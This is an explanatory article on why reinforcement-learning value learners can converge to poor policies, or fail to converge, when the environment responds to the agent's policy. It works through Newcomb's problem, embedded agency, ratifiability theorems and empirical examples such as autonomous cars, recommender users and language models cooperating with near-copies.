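# Why value learning in a fixed Markov decision process is not enough for embedded agents whose environment responds to their policy

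## What does a value learner assume about its environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Everything the agent acts on and receives observations from is its environment. Many of the field's standard algorithms work by value learning, which means they estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation, then choose the actions with the highest estimates. The method's strong mathematical guarantees hold for environments, such as a maze, that react to what the agent does and not to how it decides. A road may not meet this condition if the other drivers know how the agent tends to drive. Some researchers argue that an agent in such an environment needs a decision theory (a rule for ranking its options) as well as value estimates.

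In reinforcement learning, a value learner learns the expected reward of actions and takes the reward itself as given. In AI safety, however, "value learning" usually means getting a system to learn what people want. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term in a related way, for an agent that must learn the goals of the agent that built it.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

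*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the Markov decision process (MDP) and its near variants as the field's standard mathematical model of an environment, and criticizes the field for having no comparable model of an agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines an MDP by six parts: a finite set of states; a finite set of actions; a transition function T(s, a), which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s; a bounded reward function R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state; a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1; and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state carries all the information from the agent's history that is relevant to the next reward and the next state.

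A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all of the probability on one action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor γ keeps the sum finite when there are infinitely many steps and makes earlier rewards worth more than later ones of the same size. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

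The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The highest values that any policy can achieve, Q⋆, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the expectation E is over the next state s′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. Q⋆ is the equation's only solution, and anyone who knows the transition and reward functions can find it by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An agent that takes the highest-valued action in every state follows an optimal policy. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so an agent never gains by randomising.

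Usually the agent does not know T or R. Q-learning gets round this. The algorithm comes from Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and Royal Holloway, the London university college, describes its novelty as learning to control an MDP without modelling the transition probabilities or expected rewards at all. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking a in s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, it changes one entry:

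Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate η sets how far the update moves the old estimate toward the new one.

In a small example from Murphy, three cells, s1, s2 and s3, stand in a column with an exit at each end, and the only reward is a 1 for stepping down out of s3. All entries in the table start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first episode happens to end with that step, so the entry for going down from s3 becomes 1. In the second episode the agent steps down from s2 to s3 and receives no reward, but the best entry at s3 is now 1, so the entry for going down from s2 rises to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. (Had η been 0.5 from the start, the entry for s3 would have been only 0.5 by then, and the entry for s2 would have risen to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.) An episode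 later the entry for going down from s1 reaches 0.81, as the effect of the reward spreads back through the table one cell at a time.

In an MDP with a table of this kind, Q-learning converges to Q⋆ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates decline at a suitable pace. The source of the experience matters little. Murphy notes that it can come from older versions of the policy, or from the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning.

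### The policy as a missing input

A value learner that reuses old data assumes that the reward for an action does not depend on the policy that chose it. Without this assumption, what an action earned under last month's policy would not be evidence about what it will earn under today's. In an MDP the assumption holds by construction, because the reward function R takes only a state, an action and a next state as inputs, not the policy π.

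More general definitions of an environment also omit the agent's policy as an input. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer for a newer theory of learning under uncertainty, defines an environment as a function from a history and an action to a probability distribution over observations. A policy is a separate function from histories to distributions over actions. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the policy's and the environment's factors at each step, so changing the policy changes only the policy's factors. The environment can still depend on everything the agent has done so far. In the primer's example, a lever is certain to give a bird seeds if the bird last visited a different lever, and otherwise gives them with probability 0.5. But the environment cannot depend on what the agent was disposed to do, or would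 have done in a case that never came up.

Researchers often treat other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is exact as long as those agents' behaviour stays fixed, but wrong once they are learning too, because the transition function then drifts during training. A predictor causes a different problem. It may follow one fixed rule for ever, such as "estimate what this agent tends to do, and respond accordingly", without learning anything new, but the reward for a given action still changes whenever the agent's policy does.

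Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, put the missing input back. Their Newcomblike decision process (NDP) has states, actions, a transition function, a bounded reward function and a discount factor, like an MDP, but with these signatures:

T(s, a, π) gives a distribution over next states

R(s, a, s′, π) gives a distribution over rewards

T and R are defined even when π never takes a in s, so we can always ask what reward an untried action would yield under the current policy. An MDP is the special case in which neither function depends on the policy: T(s, a, π) = T(s, a, π′) for every pair of policies π and π′, and likewise for R. Every MDP is therefore an NDP, and an NDP in which T or R does depend on the policy is a policy-dependent environment.

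When the environment responds to the policy, action values depend on the policy in a new way. In an MDP, Q^π(s, a) depends on π only through later choices. If γ = 0, those choices don't count, so each action in each state has the same value under every policy. In an NDP, the value can still vary with π at γ = 0, because the policy can directly affect the immediate reward. This effect can appear with only one state and one step, which is why much of the discussion uses bandits, which are decision problems with a single state.

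NDPs also lack some convenient properties of MDPs. In some NDPs, every optimal policy is randomised, and which policy is optimal can depend on where the agent starts. If T and R vary continuously with π, an optimal policy exists for any given distribution over starting states. Bell and colleagues think this condition is realistic in many cases. Even someone with the agent's source code often can't read exact probabilities from it and will instead estimate them by running the code many times, and these estimates vary smoothly with the policy.

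### Newcomb's problem

The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, someone good at predicting the agent put $1,000,000 into the opaque box if they expected one-boxing, and left it empty if they expected two-boxing.

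The contents of the boxes are already settled, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet agents of the kind that take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while agents of the kind that take both tend to leave with a thousand. Philosophers have long disagreed about which choice is right. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory, which counts what an action is evidence for, recommends taking one.

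Bell and colleagues turn the puzzle into a one-state NDP with smaller stakes. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy one-boxes. The predictor reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, and two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. On average one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing 5 + 10p. A policy that mixes the two earns

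p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability p of one-boxing | Average pay for one-boxing | Average pay for two-boxing | Average pay for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, but the best policy in the last column never two-boxes. This small problem, the Newcomb bandit, contains most of the disagreement between supporters and critics of value learning.

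The environment's dependence on the policy also breaks the Bellman optimality equation. With one state and γ = 0, the equation reduces to the claim that the optimal policy earns the highest action value. The optimal policy here always one-boxes (p = 1) and earns 10, but the highest action value under that policy is 15, the payoff for two-boxing while the predictor still expects one-boxing. No agent can earn that 15 regularly, because an agent that regularly two-boxes has a different p.

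A Q-learner's table has one cell for each action, but the value that cell is meant to hold depends on p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. While the agent one-boxes nine times in ten, it estimates the value of one-boxing at about 9 and of two-boxing at about 14. If it drifts to one-boxing once in ten, its estimates from new data are about 1 and 6. Both pairs are correct for the policy that produced them. The agent also correctly estimates the difference between the actions as 5 each time, but it can't tell from that difference which p would be best.

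Bell and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary MDP can model most tellings of this example. In those tellings, the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot make its choice less predictable by randomising, so the chance that the opaque box is full depends on the action alone. Bell and colleagues prefer their own version for AI because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can predict the distribution it draws from.

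### Embedded agents

Work on embedded agency gives a reason to expect that some real agents will face Newcomb bandits. It starts from the fact that any real agent is part of the world it acts on.

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and choose the input with the best output. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is part of that environment, and she will make only one choice in the end, so it is unclear what function she should be maximising.

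Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a learner that considers every computable environment at once. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it has more computational power than any environment it considers. Embedded agents, by contrast, lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and modify themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these traits are entangled and do not divide the subject neatly.

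An embedded agent such as Emmy is smaller than its world, and this matters for value learning in two ways. First, the world can contain copies of the agent, near-copies, and others who model it well enough to predict it. This happens in Newcomb's problem and in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent must decide whether to cooperate with an exact duplicate of itself. Second, the agent cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the world. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a large set of possible worlds and discards those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot hold even one correct candidate. This violates realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses.

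Q-learning is a dualistic method in this sense. It searches for the action with the highest entry in a table, as if outcomes were a function of actions that the table gradually fills in. More generally, Abel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning's focus on environments obscures the role of the agent. They list embedded agency and the agent-environment boundary among the questions that the field currently struggles to study in a general way.

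Being embedded in an environment makes it possible for others to predict an agent, but it doesn't mean that anyone does. A program that adjusts the heating in an empty building is as physical as any other, yet nobody is trying to predict it. How often anyone predicts an agent and acts on the prediction is an empirical question.

### The argument in premises

The case against relying on value learning alone has five steps.

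1. Embedded agents meet policy-dependent environments.
2. Value learning can fail in such environments.
3. Redescribing the environment, for instance by adding the prediction to the state, does not always restore an MDP in which value learning works.
4. An embedded agent's model of its world will be misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among its hypotheses.
5. So an embedded agent needs a rule for evaluating policies, in addition to estimates of action values.

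The wording of the conclusion comes from Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They cite the finding of Bell and colleagues that value learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, those whose actions are all best given that the agent follows that policy, and may never reach an optimal one. They write that this "suggests" that policy-dependent environments call for "a decision-theoretic treatment that goes beyond ordinary value learning in fixed MDPs", and that level of caution seems about right.

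Premises 2 and 4 raise separate problems, although Aryal and colleagues mostly discuss them together. Solving one does not necessarily solve the other. An agent in the Newcomb bandit could know both payoff formulas exactly, and its table of action values would still omit how the policy's value changes with p. Conversely, an agent that nobody predicts can still go wrong because the world is more complicated than any of its hypotheses.

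The step to the conclusion that value learning is not enough is also open to dispute, and Bell and colleagues might dispute it themselves. They expect that the most realistic way to get good behaviour in policy-dependent environments is to extend value learning so that its failures are detected and corrected. They argue that value-learning algorithms are already well developed and that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. Sometimes no correction is necessary. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value learners find the optimal policy, which is to play each move a third of the time. Bell and colleagues also mention learning the expected reward of whole policies instead, which would in principle avoid the failures they describe, but they leave open how practical that would be.

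## Which real environments respond to an agent's policy?

Any environment with other people or programs in it will respond to an agent somehow, but not always to its policy. A driver who brakes because the car ahead has just swerved is reacting to an action, which an MDP can represent, but one who pulls out because cars of that make always give way is reacting to a policy. Only cases of the second kind support the claim that embedded agents face policy-dependent environments, and they must be common or serious enough to matter.

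### Three grades of dependence

The cases differ in what the others have to go on.

| What others have to go on | Example | When they can respond to a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's past actions | A shopper avoids a seller who overcharged her last week | After they have seen the agent act on it |
| A reputation or a published description | Drivers have read that a fleet of cars is cautious | When word of it reaches them |
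| The policy itself, as source code, a copy or a simulation | A trading program runs a rival's code before making an offer | Before the agent has acted at all |

Reactions to past actions cause the least trouble for value learning, since a designer can often restore an MDP by adding a record of those actions to the state. Reputation is still a function of the agent's history if it rests only on what people have seen the agent do, although that history may be long and spread over many people's memories. But people can learn from a published description of the agent what it would do in situations that have never come up. Someone with the source code can find this out without a description, by running the agent in any situation they like.

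### Cautious cars

Bell and colleagues use a driving example to show how policy dependence can make a well-run experiment misleading. A company wants to know whether its autonomous vehicles should drive carefully or aggressively. Each day a car picks a style at random. Other drivers don't know which it picked, so they treat the car the same either way, and any difference in accidents or journey times comes from the car's own driving. Presumably careful driving does better, because the fall in accidents outweighs the extra time.

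The company then makes all its cars careful. Other drivers learn, by reading about the cars or meeting them often, that the cars rarely take risks, and start to cut them off and deny them right of way. Journeys take much longer than they did on the trial's careful days, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the value of careful driving when other drivers don't expect it, but the company needed to know its value once they do.

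Bell and colleagues compare timid driving to two-boxing in the Newcomb bandit. In a trial that picks each action half the time (p = 0.5), two-boxing pays 10 on average and one-boxing pays 5. An agent that acts on this result and always two-boxes will earn 5, less than the 7.5 it averaged during the trial.

The company could measure how local drivers respond by using one driving style throughout a city, waiting until they had learned it, and then comparing cities. This would be slow and expensive, because each city would provide only one observation, instead of one per car per day.

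Bell and colleagues cite a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* and a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, *Ready to Bully Automated Vehicles on Public Roads?*, as evidence that people bully timid autonomous vehicles. Bell and colleagues use this example to explain the mechanism, but they don't say how much time or safety is lost to the bullying.

They also concede a good deal to a sceptic. Most of an autonomous vehicle's environment, they write, changes only in response to its actions. This matters because a weak dependence on the policy may not change which policy is best. Suppose the predictor in the Newcomb bandit reads the agent's policy only a fraction w of the time, and otherwise fills the opaque box with a fixed probability c. The box is then full with probability wp + (1 − w)c. Two-boxing still pays 5 more than one-boxing, and the policy as a whole earns

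10 · [wp + (1 − w)c] + 5 · (1 − p)

Going from p = 0 to p = 1 changes this by 10w − 5, so always one-boxing is the better policy only if w is above one half. Below that, two-boxing is both the best action and the best policy, and an agent loses nothing by ignoring the predictor. The threshold depends on the payoffs, so whether policy dependence matters has to be measured in each case.

### Search, music and phone data

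Online platforms offer better measurements, but the largest effects they show are mostly responses to actions. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes a browser extension that rearranged search results for 85 volunteers over five months. For each query, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. The analysis covered 45,625 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a smaller effect from an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement got 21% more clicks in the top slot than it would have in the second.

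A value learner can handle effects like these, because the arrangement of the page is the action, the click is the reward, and the learner can estimate how the arrangement affects clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that rearranging the results of one query does not alter what the user does on the next, which excludes any response to the ranking policy. They kept the changes small partly to protect this assumption. They report that an earlier experiment on Bing, for a European Commission investigation, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. People may well respond to a ranking policy once they have seen enough of a bad one, but they would be reacting to past actions.

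To isolate a response to the policy, an experimenter has to hold the system's actions fixed and change only what people believe about how it chooses them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an online lab experiment that did this with a purpose-built music player. The analysis covered 657 participants, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player picked every song at random, whatever the participant did. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes. Another group read the same about how long they spent on each song, and a control group read nothing new.

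Participants in the "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 in the "listening time" group. Some of this difference could come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But the "listening time" group also liked or disliked 3.0 fewer songs than the control group, even though its instructions never mentioned likes. Its participants seem to have inferred that likes now counted for less.

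Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the algorithm's description mattered more to these participants, as it should have if people were carefully steering the algorithm. They suggest that these participants were following a habit from other platforms, where they assume that likes count most. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they try to steer the algorithms they use in daily life.

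The experiment is good evidence that behaviour can depend on a policy even when every action stays the same. A platform's old data may therefore be a poor guide to a new algorithm, because users produced it while trying to influence the old one. However, participants responded to a description of the algorithm. If a platform changed its algorithm in secret, users would have nothing to respond to until they noticed a difference in what it recommended.

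A field experiment in Kenya showed some participants the actual rule that set their payments. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. The app resembled those that Kenyan lenders use to set credit limits. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the user was a high earner. According to an appendix in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), some participants, chosen at random, learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the payment formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings more for every 10 calls and 1 shilling less for every 10 texts. They had sliders for working out what any pattern of phone use would earn, so they could in effect simulate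 the policy before it had paid them anything.

In the 2023 version of the study, disclosing the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard machine-learning rules by 17% on average. This figure measures the extra effect of knowing the formula, since participants who knew only the target could also try to game the rule. The drop was only 6% for rules that Björkegren and colleagues had designed to anticipate people's response. To build these rules, they first paid people for single behaviours, such as each text sent in the evening, and measured how much the behaviour changed. In their model, the change is proportional to the payment per unit divided by a measure of how hard the behaviour is to change. They estimate this measure at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so the same payment per unit changes texts about 14 times as much as calls. They then looked for the rule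 that would predict best after people had adjusted to it.

### Copies and near-copies

A program can interact with an exact copy of itself, which follows the same policy. If a developer retrains the program, both copies change at once. Suppose the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each copy cooperates with probability p and draws its move independently, so the average payoff is 2p for cooperating and 1 + 2p for defecting. These are the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit divided by five. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, but the policy's average payoff is 1 + p, so two copies that always cooperate get 2 each, while two that always defect get 1 each.

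Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that interacting agents already often run on models from the same family. Exact copies are rarer, since they would also need the same instructions and surrounding software. Kundu and colleagues therefore tested how language models respond when told how similar the other player is to them. They used nine models and five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, stag hunt and chicken. In the main experiment, they gave each model a similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, and had it choose a move in a single prisoner's dilemma. They sampled each decision ten times.

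When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the instructions gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so in 70% of samples, and never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two moves throughout. Cooperation was much harder to get in the public goods game, which has more than two players.

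Kundu and colleagues offer a simple model of the common pattern. Let b be the probability that the other player will change its move if the agent does. With the payoffs above, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gets 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2b on average. If b is more than one half, this is less than the 2 it would get by continuing to cooperate. An agent that abandons mutual defection expects 2b, which is more than the 1 it would get by continuing to defect if b is more than one half. So when b is above one half, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome. The models' written reasoning fits this account fairly well, since it was mainly about the agent's own payoff and rarely about the good of both players. But the calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence about the other player's, and a causal decision theorist would reject that and defect at any score.

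These results show that a language model's move can depend on what it reads about how similar its counterpart is to it, but not that the move depends on the counterpart's policy. In the main experiment, Kundu and colleagues stated the score, so the counterpart's policy could have changed completely without affecting the model's move. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the instructions said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised such scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%.

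A later experiment did tie the score to behaviour. Kundu and colleagues gave five of the models the same test questions, computed how similar their answers were, and had the models play each other with the resulting scores. When the questions were about moral choices, the models mostly cooperated, and the average payoff was 1.73, close to the 2 that full cooperation would bring. When the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models' answers differed widely, the average payoff was 1.02 because the models almost always defected. A model's policy therefore affected how others treated it, but through its answers to a test that somebody else had chosen.

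## Where does a value learner end up in such an environment?

In an MDP, Q-learning ends up at the optimal policy if it explores enough and its learning rates are suitable. In a policy-dependent environment, it may settle on a policy much worse than the best one available, or it may never settle. Bell and colleagues proved theorems about when each can happen. The theorems cover learners that estimate action values and increasingly favour the actions with the highest estimates, as most standard value-learning algorithms do.

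### Learning to two-box

In the Newcomb bandit, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing 5 + 10p, where p is the probability of one-boxing, so two-boxing is always worth 5 more. A learner whose estimates stay accurate as its policy changes will therefore two-box more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, which lowers the value of both actions equally, so the gap stays at 5 and the learner keeps shifting towards two-boxing until p = 0. The value of the whole policy is 5 + 5p, so each drop of 0.1 in p lowers that value by 0.5. The learner ends up earning 5, half of the 10 it could have earned by always one-boxing.

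How close the learner gets to p = 0 depends on how it turns its estimates into a policy. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, while a low one puts almost all the probability on the action with the highest estimate. With accurate estimates, a softmax learner in the Newcomb bandit one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + exp(5/β)).

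| Temperature β | Probability of one-boxing | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 7.19 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 6.34 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 5.03 |

Designers usually lower the temperature during training, because in an MDP an agent that has found the best action should stop taking the others. In this environment, the average reward falls as the temperature falls. The agent gets more reward at higher temperatures, when it still often takes the action with the lower value in its table.

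The other common rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε, an ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, and otherwise it picks one of the other actions at random. Designers usually let ε shrink towards zero as well.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues describe the possible end points with an idea from philosophy. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, each action that it sometimes takes has the highest action value under that same policy:

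π(a | s) > 0 only if Q^π(s, a) = max over a′ of Q^π(s, a′)

A policy is weakly ratifiable if, in each state, all the actions it sometimes takes have equal values, even if an action it never takes would have a higher value.

In the Newcomb bandit, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable, but so is every deterministic policy, because weak ratifiability compares only the actions a policy takes, and a deterministic policy takes one action in each state. A mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing is neither strongly nor weakly ratifiable, because one-boxing is worth 5 less than two-boxing under that policy.

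The idea comes from ratificationism, which separates a decision from the act it selects. Roughly, on this view, a decision is rational only if, once the agent has made it, no other act has higher expected utility than the acts the decision selects. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiability, but the theorems use the idea only to describe where learners end up.

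A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle that Gibbard and Harper published in 1976, Death will come tomorrow for someone who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has chosen a city based on a prediction of their policy. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent gets a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. If the agent stays with probability d, the expected reward is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing. Whichever city the agent favours is the worse choice, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. That policy is also the best, because the agent's overall expected reward is 20d(1 − d), which reaches its maximum of 5 when d is one half.

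In other problems the best policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where x is the probability of taking the first:

First action: 1 − 100(x − ½)²

Second action: −100(x − ½)²

The environment penalises the agent for straying from an even mixture, whichever action it takes, and the first action always gives 1 more reward than the second. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its expected reward is x − 100(x − ½)². This is highest at x = 101/200, where it is about 0.50, but the two actions still differ in value by 1. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take the first action, which gives a reward of −24. In the Newcomb bandit, a learner that settles on the ratifiable policy still gets half of the best possible reward, but nothing guarantees this in general. Replacing the 100 with a larger number can make the loss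 arbitrarily large.

A policy π is strongly ratifiable if it is optimal in the ordinary MDP obtained by freezing the environment as it is under π. (Research on performative prediction calls such a policy performatively stable.) Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that every continuous NDP, meaning one whose transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The theorem requires that any mixture of optimal policies also be optimal, which is true in every MDP. It also requires that a slight change in π never create optimal policies far from all the previous ones, which continuity ensures.

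If the environment's response to the policy is not continuous, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose that Death always goes to Damascus if the agent stays there with probability one half or more, and always goes to Aleppo otherwise. If the agent chooses each city half the time, Death is always in Damascus, so fleeing is worth 10 and staying 0. If the agent favours one city, Death goes there, and the agent would do better in the other. No policy is therefore ratifiable, although choosing evenly still earns 5 on average, the most any policy can earn.

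### Why a learner cannot settle anywhere else

Bell and colleagues' main theorem is that if a value learner's policy converges, it converges to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

- The learner is greedy in the limit. For any fixed margin, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate falls short of the highest by more than that margin goes to zero.
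- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true action values under the policy that it converges to.

To prove this, suppose the learner's policy converges to some π, and an action a is worse than the best action under π by an amount δ. Because the estimates become accurate, the estimate for action a eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest estimate. The learner is greedy in the limit, so its probability of taking action a goes to zero, and π must therefore assign that action probability zero. The same reasoning applies to every inferior action, so π takes only the best ones.

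The learner only checks whether some action would be better than the ones it now takes, with the environment's response to π held fixed. Nothing in the proof compares π with other policies. In the Newcomb bandit, always one-boxing fails the learner's check because two-boxing would give a reward of 15.

Both conditions are needed. A softmax learner whose temperature stays at 5 never becomes greedy, so it settles at p = 0.27, which isn't ratifiable. The accuracy condition fails when a learner stops exploring. Suppose a learner's table starts at zero, it happens to one-box first, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. It earns 10 and keeps one-boxing. It never learns that two-boxing would earn it 15, and it earns more over time than it would if it had learned this.

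In a second theorem, Bell and colleagues show that if the estimates become accurate only for the actions that the learner takes infinitely often, the policy it converges to must still be weakly ratifiable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the related point that a Bayesian learner in an ordinary environment can come to predict the value of its own policy correctly without learning the value of actions it doesn't take. This is a reason to explore more in such an environment, since an untried action might be better, but more exploration in the Newcomb bandit leads the learner away from the best policy.

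The accuracy condition holds for many standard algorithms. Bell and colleagues prove it for tables updated by Q-learning and by SARSA, a variant whose updates use the next action the agent takes instead of the best one in the table. The proof requires the NDP to be continuous and the agent's exploration and learning rates to meet the usual conditions for Q-learning in an MDP. As the agent's policy converges, so does the environment's response to it, and the agent eventually faces something very close to a fixed MDP. The usual argument for Q-learning then applies, with old errors shrinking by a factor of γ while the remaining drift in the environment fades.

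The theorem also covers learners that use a neural network instead of a table, provided the network's estimates converge to the true values, which is a substantial assumption. According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), many methods have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) when several agents learn at once with non-linear function approximators such as neural networks. One of these methods is independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment.

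### Learners that never settle

The theorem applies only if the policy converges, and in some problems, such as Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner that explores infinitely often never does. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to mix evenly between the two cities, but the learner puts probability 1 − ε on one of them. As ε shrinks, its policy gets further from an even mixture, and the city it favours becomes the more dangerous one. The learner discovers this by exploring and switches to the other city, which then becomes the more dangerous one, so it switches again.

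Softmax can do better because it can mix in any proportion. It settles on an even mixture as the temperature falls to zero only if the difference between its two estimates shrinks faster than the temperature. In Death in Damascus, the environment pushes the learner towards an even mixture, because an action loses value when the agent favours it. In other environments, favouring an action makes it more valuable.

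Bell and colleagues built a bandit of this second kind, the Repellor Problem, to show that softmax can fail too. The agent has three actions, which it takes with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃. The average reward for action i is

πᵢ₊₁ + 8,788 · πᵢ · (π₁ − ¼)(π₂ − ¼)(π₃ − ¼)

Here the first action counts as the one after the third, and the long second term applies only when all three probabilities are at least one quarter. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of about 2.03.

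Suppose the learner is close to this policy, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The rewards for the three actions are then about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner's most likely action has the highest reward, so the learner takes it even more often and moves away from the even mixture. Once any probability drops below one quarter, the second term is zero and no policy has an expected reward above one third. Each action's reward is then the probability of the next action. A learner that mostly takes the first action therefore does best to switch to the third, then from the third to the second, and then back to the first.

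Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero has probability 1 of never converging in the Repellor Problem. The proof assumes that the learner explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action. It also assumes rewards noisy enough that no two estimates are ever exactly equal. A bandit can therefore have an optimal policy that is also its only ratifiable policy, yet a standard value learner can't converge to that policy.

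Bell and colleagues also ran simulations, in which softmax learners converged in many NDPs if the temperature fell slowly enough. They studied this in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where dying in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, the expected reward is 10 − 5a for going there and 10a for staying in Damascus. The two are equal at a = 2/3, which is both the only strongly ratifiable policy and the best one, with an expected reward of about 6.67. The asymmetry makes it easier to tell whether a learner has found the answer. In the original problem the answer is an even mix, and a softmax learner at a high temperature mixes almost evenly whatever it has learned.

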